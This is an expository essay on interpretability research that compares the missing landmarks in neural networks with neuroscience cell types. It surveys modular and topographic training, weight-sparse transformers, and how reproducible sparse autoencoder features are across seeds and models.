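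Training then proceeds as usual, and in fully connected networks it didn't undo the grouping. After pruning, networks that classified handwritten digits had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 without tags. This means about 48% of the connection strength at a typical cluster led out of it, down from 74%. Accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% without tags. The method mostly failed in convolutional networks, where the researchers used a milder $\beta$ of 0.8. After pruning, none of those networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions.

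A low n-cut shows that the weights are still grouped, but not whether the groups match the original tags or what each group does. Even if the tags survived perfectly, they would be poor landmarks, because the method treats all ten alike and doesn't tag the inputs or outputs. Neurons that detect loops are as likely to end up with tag 3 as with tag 7. It is as if every mouse had ten cortical areas and chance decided which became visual. In a real mouse, the visual cortex receives fibers from the part of the thalamus that gets input from the eyes. A designer could try something similar by tagging the inputs too, for instance giving tag 3 to the left half of the picture.

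Filan and colleagues also tried a penalty that acts throughout training. It uses the eigenvalues of the spectral clustering matrix, which change smoothly with the weights. If the $k$th-smallest eigenvalue is low, the network is easy to cut into $k$ parts. In the four-neuron network used earlier to explain the n-cut, with lines of strength 0.9 and 0.1, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.2, the same as the best n-cut. With lines of strength 0.6 and 0.4, both would be 0.8.

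The team penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in ten small networks that classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. After pruning, the average n-cut was 5.51, compared with 7.11 without the penalty, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty reduced accuracy little, if at all, but the penalized networks were on average less clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. This suggests that the penalty mainly changed the sizes of the weights rather than grouping the large ones together.

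### Short wires

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that brains are more modular than artificial networks because connecting distant neurons is expensive. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, places every neuron at a point in space and makes long connections costly:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\sum d\,|w|$$

Here $d$ is the length of a connection, $w$ is its weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. The full version also has a small penalty on each neuron's bias.

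Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so the program also swaps neurons. Suppose two inputs sit at positions 0 and 1, with a neuron directly above each at a height of 0.1. Each neuron receives only the input on the far side, with a weight of 1. If length is horizontal plus vertical distance, the two connections have a total weighted length of $2\times1.1=2.2$. Swapping the neurons, along with their weights, reduces this to $2\times0.1=0.2$. The swap doesn't change the network's output, because of the same permutation symmetry that leaves researchers without landmarks.

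The resulting networks are easy to read by eye. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas, one using only inputs 2 and 4 and the other only inputs 1 and 3, it split into two separate halves. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. Errors on the formulas grew more, in one case elevenfold, though from a very low level.

A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules seem to supply partial evidence that the network must add up. The researchers compare this to majority voting, but a majority vote among three should survive the loss of one voter.

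The team also retrained this network from other seeds. The modules varied a good deal, but their number was usually odd, and one small wiring pattern, in which three neurons feed one, appeared many times. Even random changes of about one millionth to the starting weights altered the later part of the network, although the modules stayed mostly where they were. So a researcher could expect certain kinds of structure in a new run, but not a particular module at a fixed position.

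All of these were toy problems that ran on a laptop processor in two hours or less. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for large language models.

### Maps of nouns and verbs

Researchers have trained larger networks with a different spatial rule, which asks neighbors to behave alike. *TopoLM*, a language model of roughly the size of GPT-2 small, arranges the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28 × 28 grid. For each layer, its training loss includes the term

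$$SL=\tfrac12\big(1-\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf r,\mathbf d)\big)$$

where $\mathbf r$ lists how strongly each pair of units correlates in activity, and $\mathbf d$ lists one divided by the distance between them. Take three units in a row. The two neighboring pairs have inverse distances of 1, and the outer pair has 0.5. If the neighbors correlate at 0.8 and the outer pair at 0.2, closeness and similarity match perfectly and the penalty is 0. If the neighbors correlate at 0.2 and the outer pair at 0.8, the penalty is 1. To save computation, the program applies the rule to a few small neighborhoods at a time.

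After training on text alone, the model had patches that responded more to nouns and others that responded more to verbs, as the human cortex does. Moran's I measures this clustering, and is near 0 when a map has no spatial pattern and near 1 when neighbors have very similar values. It was 0.48 for this model and 0.11 for one trained without the spatial term. Brain imaging gave 0.96, but imaging blurs many neurons together. Blurring the models' maps in the same way raised the scores to 0.81 for this model and 0.60 for the model without the spatial term, so much of the clustering in a blurred map can come from the blurring. The noun and verb patches were also much clearer for concrete words than for abstract ones, which fits an earlier imaging study.

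The spatial term made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Its loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the ordinary model, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 10% less probability. It scored lower than the ordinary model on a grammar test (0.71 versus 0.76) but higher on a set of language-understanding tasks (0.68 versus 0.65).

In this model, a unit's position predicts its function because the loss rewards that. If one unit responds most to verbs, its neighbors probably do too, and an experimenter could silence the whole patch. The separation of nouns and verbs is a finding, since the penalty didn't specify it. But the penalty, like a wiring cost, stays the same if the map is rotated or mirrored, so it doesn't determine which corner the verb patch occupies. The study trained only one topographic model and one ordinary one, so it can't show whether the patch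 would form in the same place if the model were retrained.

Each layer also has its own map. The researchers shuffled the positions between layers because otherwise the model satisfied the rule by passing one pattern through every layer. They acknowledge that the model therefore has no continuous tissue like the brain's. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that puts its vision, hearing and language parts on one sheet, where every unit has a fixed position in a shared coordinate system. But a trainable mapping computes the units on the sheet from each layer's activations, so they are not the model's original neurons.

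Another approach applies the spatial rule to weights. *TopoNets* (2025) arranges a layer's neurons on a sheet, with each neuron's incoming weights stacked at its position. It rewards the network when blurring the sheet changes the weights little, so neighboring neurons develop similar incoming weights. *TopoNets* uses the rule in image classifiers and in language models, including one with 125 million parameters. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025) adapts the rule to a network that processes sound.

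### Fewer connections

A designer can also leave neurons without labels or positions but make their wiring simple enough to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

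The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it when every other part was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

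This circuit comes close to having a landmark that doesn't depend on function. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without using examples of the task. Quotation marks are tokens with known places in the vocabulary, so a researcher could start from them in a second model and follow the few remaining weights. The team thinks this would be harder for two more complicated circuits, whose components have many more connections.

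The circuit may also recur across models. The team trained another sparse model, with four layers, to match the internal computations of an ordinary one, and the sparse model's circuit for closing strings looked similar to the first. When the researchers changed the channel for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. But this compares only two sparse models, and the resemblance is a qualitative judgment. The parts would also still be numbered differently in each run.

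Researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake in models they had not taken apart. The circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list should dilute the average and make the model miss the outer bracket. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The shared mistake is a reason to look for the same circuit in ordinary models, though it doesn't prove that they use it.

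Sparse models take much more computation than tags or maps. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. Instead, they propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and using the recurring circuits as a guide to larger models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports part of this plan, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

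Limiting activity instead of connections may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only a few neurons in each MLP layer be active at once. In their main model, at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active for any token. A second language model read the texts that most activated each sampled neuron, wrote a description of the neuron, and used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to new texts. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

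That ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse one. The team also extracted circuits for 15 predictions. In 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12. All 35 models in the study used the same random seed, so the study can't show whether the same neurons would form with a different seed.

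### An atlas of one model

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) catalogues which parts of one of OpenAI's sparse models respond to each of 106 elements of Python. These are 43 constructions, such as loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as `list` and `print`. For each element, Wilam recorded which of the 2,048 outputs of each MLP layer were active across many different snippets of code. He calls the resulting sets circuits, but they list only active units and don't include connections like those Gao and colleagues traced.

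A unit that is active whenever the code contains a `break` statement might be responding to the word "break" rather than to the statement. Wilam therefore also tested snippets in which the word appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. In layer 5, about 30% of the units for six simple statements, including `break` and `import`, responded to the statement but not to the bare word, compared with 9% for constructions that contain other code, such as loops, and 3% for built-in objects. The paper's headline figure of 62.5% comes from a stricter threshold that left only 16 units across all six statements.

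Wilam didn't switch any units off, so some may play no part in the model's predictions. He also reports 1,276 combinations of constructions and objects, although 43 × 63 is 2,709, so it's unclear which ones the study covered.

A mouse cell atlas describes cell types that researchers expect to find in other mice. Wilam's atlas mostly lists the locations of units in a single set of weights, which is useful to anyone who downloads the same model. One pattern could also hold in other models. The six simple statements have little in common in meaning but used similar sets of units, and Wilam suggests that this is because none of them contains other code. He predicts that similar groupings will appear in other models and programming languages, but he has not yet tested this.

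## Can dictionary learning supply the missing types?

Labels, spatial rules and sparse weights only help if someone applies them during training, but most researchers want to understand models that already exist. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across such models, they found clear counterparts for only about 1–4% of neurons. Dictionary learning looks instead for directions that involve many neurons. If it returned the same features on every run, those features could serve as the cell types of a language model.

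### More features than neurons

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on both legal citations and the word "rugby". One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. It can do so if each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active at a time.

Suppose two units have to represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

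$$u_1=(1,0),\qquad u_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad u_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds up the results and applies ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the three sums are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, which identifies the right features at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel out, so the information is lost. The code therefore works as long as the features are rarely active together. The first unit is involved in all three features, so studying it alone would be confusing.

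Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that a single neuron can be polysemantic by accident, even in an untrained network, while superposition concerns a whole layer. They also trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field explained the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex as a sparse code, in which a few neurons active at a time represent many possible signals.

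### A sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations $x$ of one layer and computes

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$ with one number for each feature in the dictionary, nearly all of them zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, in proportion to their activations, to get $\hat x$, an approximate copy of $x$. Training minimizes

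$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second penalizes activity, usually through the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. For GPT-2 small, a typical SAE rewrites 768 numbers as 16,384, at most 64 of them nonzero.

Researchers then need to find out what each feature responds to. They usually have a language model describe it and then score the description, much as Korznikov and colleagues did for neurons.

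An SAE is itself a small network with one hidden layer, so its features, like neurons, have no fixed order. To compare two dictionaries, researchers have to match their features, often with the Hungarian algorithm. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

### One plane, two sets of axes

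Two dictionaries can hold the same information without having a single feature in common. Suppose one has the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the other has the same axes rotated by 45 degrees:

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big),\qquad \Big(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)$$

If we ignore the rule that feature activations can't be negative, either dictionary can reproduce any point in the plane. But the highest cosine between a feature in one dictionary and any feature in the other is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. At a threshold of 0.8, no features match, although both dictionaries span the same plane. At 0.7, the threshold most studies use, both features match. In four dimensions, two sets of axes can be placed so that every cosine between them is 0.5 or −0.5, and then no features match even at 0.7.

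Dictionary learning is supposed to use sparsity to identify the right axes. If every data point lies on one of the original axes, each point takes one feature to represent in the original dictionary and two in the rotated one, so training should favor the original. If the points are spread evenly around the plane, neither set of axes is sparser, so the axes that training finds depend on the random seed.

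### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's features depend on its random seed. They trained SAEs on the same activations of the same model, in the same order, and changed only the SAEs' random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

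Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For dictionaries of about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training but fell as the dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to help.

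The features without a counterpart are often easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The Hungarian algorithm paired it with a feature in the second dictionary that responds to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages, but the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second dictionary would not have found the first feature. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses.

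### Einstein in pieces

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by "stitching", or adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates information already there.

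In a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 small, 657 features had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these responds to "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary was missing something, since its error was 0.59 higher on texts that activate this feature than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher.

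Larger dictionaries have a different problem because they can learn combinations of properties instead of the properties themselves. Imagine a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each color and each shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. With nine features, the dictionary can give each combination its own feature, so only one needs to be active. Since training rewards sparsity, it favors a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features.

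To see whether real features are combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described 49,152 features using 2,304 meta-features, about four for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-features accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

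Since small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are full of combinations, Leask and colleagues doubt that any size gives canonical units. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In a cell atlas, fine divisions nest within coarse ones, so each cluster belongs to exactly one subclass. But the Einstein feature has several parents, so small and large dictionaries don't form a tree.

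### Features of an untrained model

A feature can also have a convincing description without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the larger models, feature descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

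This control suggests that the good scores may come partly from language itself, which is already sparse because any given word is absent from most texts. A random network may pass that structure on to later layers. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things, whereas those in the random copies tended to stay tied to one token or a few.

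### Ninety-six dictionaries

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features reappear and whether the others matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it:

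$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% or so fell in between.

Switching off random sets of stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off random sets of unstable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). The features' descriptions also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable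 with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features are like the rotated axes in the plane. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still partly recovered the plane itself.

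In GPT-2, the unstable features from one seed spanned a subspace that also described the unstable features from other seeds well. This is weaker evidence than the artificial example because, by the paper's measure, that subspace fills about 60% of the available dimensions, and any two subspaces that large must overlap considerably. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognize unstable features from their directions in one dictionary and did nearly as well on a dictionary from another seed. Unstable features therefore seem to occupy similar regions each time. The researchers concede that this doesn't prove every unstable feature is a rotated version of something shared.

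They also repeated the experiment with a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable features fell sharply, even though descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking whether features are reproducible therefore reveals a problem that scoring their descriptions does not.

### Why 30% and 0.75 don't conflict

Both 0.75 and 30% are shares of features, since the average reappearance rate is also the share of one dictionary's features that have a match in a typical second one. But the studies define a match differently, so 0.75 is not a correction of 30%. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and the decoder to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues looked only at the decoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses one measure for features that have a similar direction in the other dictionary and a stricter one for features that also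 pass the encoder test.

The Llama dictionary was also eight times as large as the GPT-2 dictionaries, and larger dictionaries overlap less. It described the output of an MLP in a much bigger model, while the GPT-2 dictionaries described the residual stream. To find out how much of the gap comes from the matching rule, someone would have to apply both rules to the same dictionaries.

Other studies report different quantities. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) matches features one to one and reports the average cosine, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. This average doesn't determine the share of features that match. At a threshold of 0.7, all features would match if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but only 75% would if three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a cosine of 0.2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*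 (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as stable only if it has a match in both of two other runs. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Share matched by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 33,000 | Share matched by encoder and decoder | 42% |
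| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average share matched by decoder in another run | About 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Share matched by decoder in both other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | A language model | Average cosine of matched features | 0.80 |
| *PhysSAE* | Physics networks | Average cosine of matched features | About 0.35 |

### Can features be made more stable?

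Song and colleagues argue that researchers have given up on consistency too soon. They point to a theorem about dictionaries in which no two sparse codes give the same activations. If two such dictionaries reproduce the same suitable data exactly, with at most $k$ active features per example, they can differ only in the order and scale of their features. In a small test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs with an L1 penalty.

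The theorem is hard to apply to real SAEs. It guarantees a unique answer for a particular set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples, where $F$ is the number of features. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is about $10^{363}$ examples. The number needed in practice may be far smaller, since the small test succeeded with 50,000 examples when the formula gives 940,800. But SAEs don't reproduce the activations exactly, and nobody knows the right $F$ or $k$ for a language model.

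On GPT-2, the ranking of the two kinds of SAE was reversed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that standard SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. A version of TopK that is also trained to work with fewer active features was in between, with 72% stable features and 88% of the variance explained. Training longer helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

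Another approach is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of 16,384 features from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one.

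Lim and colleagues may have found a less compute-intensive way to tell which features to trust. They predicted a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was how similar a feature is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Activation frequency scored only 0.61. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected crowding to leave more freedom to choose different axes.

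They also checked that their matches were real. When they rotated one of the dictionaries at random, no feature reached a cosine of 0.7, as expected, since random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions have cosines of about 0.04 in size. In the real dictionaries, matched features tended to be active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had a correlation of at most 0.03. Most of these matches are therefore probably the same feature, not two directions in a shared plane. The result depends on the settings, however. With 256 active features instead of 64, the share of stable features fell from 64% to 3%.

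### From one model to another

All these comparisons retrain only the SAE. A landmark would also have to carry over to a different model, where cosine similarity can't compare the directions because they belong to different spaces. For example, the residual stream has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M and 768 in Pythia-160M.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models with the same tokenizer and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged in the same way. If the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close together in the other. Rotating a space doesn't change these distances, so the comparison doesn't require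 the models to share any axes.

The arrangements were much more alike than for random pairings, mainly in the middle layers. The researchers left out features for punctuation and spaces, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their five most activating tokens. Both choices are reasonable, since some features may have no partner, but they mean that the high scores apply only to a selected subset of the dictionary's features.

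*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by training one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 512, for example, is meant to be the same in all four. During training, the active features for a piece of text are chosen by a vote across the models or, about half the time, by using one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. Each model's features must also help to reconstruct the other models' activations.

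The shared dictionary explained 97% as much variance as separate ones. The activations of its features also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features from separate SAEs that were matched afterwards. The researchers could then freeze the dictionary and attach a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for it. This worked for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another company, and for a Qwen model with a different architecture.

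This is the closest thing yet to the shared reference brain that mouse laboratories use, because a description written for one model can be looked up for another. But training partly forces the agreement. The features' effects on the output are a better test, because training didn't optimize them. Scores for these effects had an average correlation of 0.48 between models, so Ognev and colleagues claim only partial agreement in function. They also report that dictionaries from three seeds reconstruct the activations almost equally well, but this doesn't show that the three contain the same features.

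### Neurons again

Researchers accepted the extra seed because they thought neurons were too tangled to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether they are. They looked for the smallest set of parts that Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Some searches used neurons and others used SAE features. The task had four versions, including harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should be followed by "does".

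To test a circuit $C$, they fixed everything outside it at its average, as Gao and colleagues did, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate part fixed. If the preference for "are" is 5 in the full model, 1 in the fixed model and 4.8 in the circuit, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95. They also checked that the preference disappeared when they fixed only the circuit.

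About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the mixed outputs. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

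The team then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but adjusting the "state" group did not. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

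Agreement and capitals are narrow tasks, and the researchers admit that 257 neurons are too many for a person to understand easily. Still, the results fit those of Shilov and colleagues, who found six neurons that control what follows "an" in the same family of models. For someone studying a single model, neurons have the advantage of being part of the model itself, so they have no reconstruction error and don't depend on an SAE's seed. But they give researchers only a location within the model, which becomes useless if someone retrains the model.

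### What could count as independent evidence?

Researchers find both dictionary features and cell types by using software to search a large table of measurements for regularities, and they decide how finely to divide the results. Both also replicate only in part. For cell types, the two mouse atlases had 2,009 matched clusters, fewer than half of the clusters in either atlas.

The atlases had to pass a harder test, because their makers worked with different animals and sequencing methods. SAEs that differ only in their seed train on the same activations, and in most of these studies in the same order. Comparing them is more like running the clustering software twice on one table of cells. Comparing dictionaries from separately trained models would be a closer equivalent.

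Neuroscientists can also check a cell type against evidence that the clustering didn't use, such as where the cells lie, where they formed in the embryo and where they send their fibers. Researchers have no clear equivalent for features so far. A feature's only location is its layer, which the researcher chose before training the SAE.

The most accessible candidate is a feature's effect on the output. An ordinary SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, without information about their effect on the model's predictions. If researchers match two features by their activity and then find that both raise the probability of the same words, the shared effect doesn't simply follow from the matched activity. The correlation of 0.48 in the shared dictionary suggests that such agreement exists but is far from complete. *PhysSAE* reports that its measure of where causal effects are concentrated was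 stable across retrained networks, even though the individual features changed with the SAE's seed.

Wiring could also help. Fly researchers trust a match between two neurons more if the neurons they connect to also match. Interpretability researchers could similarly check whether matched features receive input from matched features in earlier layers, but they would have to trace those connections through the same imperfect dictionaries.

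The nearest thing to lineage would be a feature's history during training. Weights from many points in training are public for some models, including Pythia. A researcher could match features between two finished models, then check the earlier weights to see when each one formed. Neither dictionary would have been trained on that information. If a feature for closing brackets formed at about the same stage in both models, and before the features that rely on it, the researcher would have some reason to treat it as a type rather than an accident of how one SAE divided the activations.

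## Does the lack of landmarks favour building tools or pursuing questions?

Interpretability researchers can respond to unstable features by looking for better ways to divide networks into parts, hoping that findings about those parts will accumulate as findings about cell types have. Or they can choose a question about one model and use whatever parts help answer it.

Neuroscience seems to be a precedent for building tools, but its tools include both procedures, such as optogenetics, and catalogues, such as cell atlases. A laboratory can use optogenetics on any cells it can target, whereas a cell atlas is useful only because other mice have the same kinds of cell. That is why funders could treat atlases as infrastructure. Interpretability already has excellent procedures for recording and changing activity, but catalogues are a problem because an entry about neuron 512 no longer applies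 after someone retrains the network.

Some of neuroscience's tools are also unproven. Lindsay (2022) writes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that the common methods of analyzing recorded activity shape the whole field, despite little empirical evidence that they quickly find what researchers are looking for. She proposes testing them on artificial networks. Some of the best results in neuroscience also began with a narrow question. Chalfie and colleagues used the worm's wiring to explain one reflex, and Kravitz and colleagues used driver lines to test one theory of movement. Other laboratories could then use the landmarks to build on the answers.

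### Units before catalogues

One argument from the missing landmarks favors work on methods:

1. Findings about a part accumulate only if researchers can find that part again in other networks.
2. No current way of dividing a network gives parts that reliably recur.
3. Researchers will have to redo a catalogue of unreliable parts once someone finds better ones.
4. So they should improve their methods before they catalogue anything on a large scale.

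Several researchers hold a similar view. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread states that mechanistic interpretability must "somehow decompose activations into independently understandable pieces". In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes his team's work as laying a foundation, mainly by trying to resolve superposition, and hopes more exciting directions will open up afterwards.

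The fullest case comes from Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who divide reverse engineering into three steps in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A failed test may mean that the description is wrong or that the split is. They report broad agreement that finding the right split remains a central problem. Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, while whole layers seem too coarse.

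Dictionary learning has problems beyond its dependence on the seed. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the dictionary's training texts. Dictionaries trained on chats have good features for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text usually lack.

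The link to landmarks is an inference, because Sharkey and colleagues mostly ask whether a method finds the right parts in a single network, not whether the same parts recur in other networks. A method could divide every network perfectly and still find different parts in each one. Brodmann's areas, by contrast, are crude units, but anatomists can find them in different brains.

The usual tests of progress don't measure recurrence either. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by a researcher who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, recommends two kinds of test. One replaces a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation, and checks whether the model still performs well. The other checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. A method could pass both tests in one model and still find nothing similar in a model from a second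 training run.

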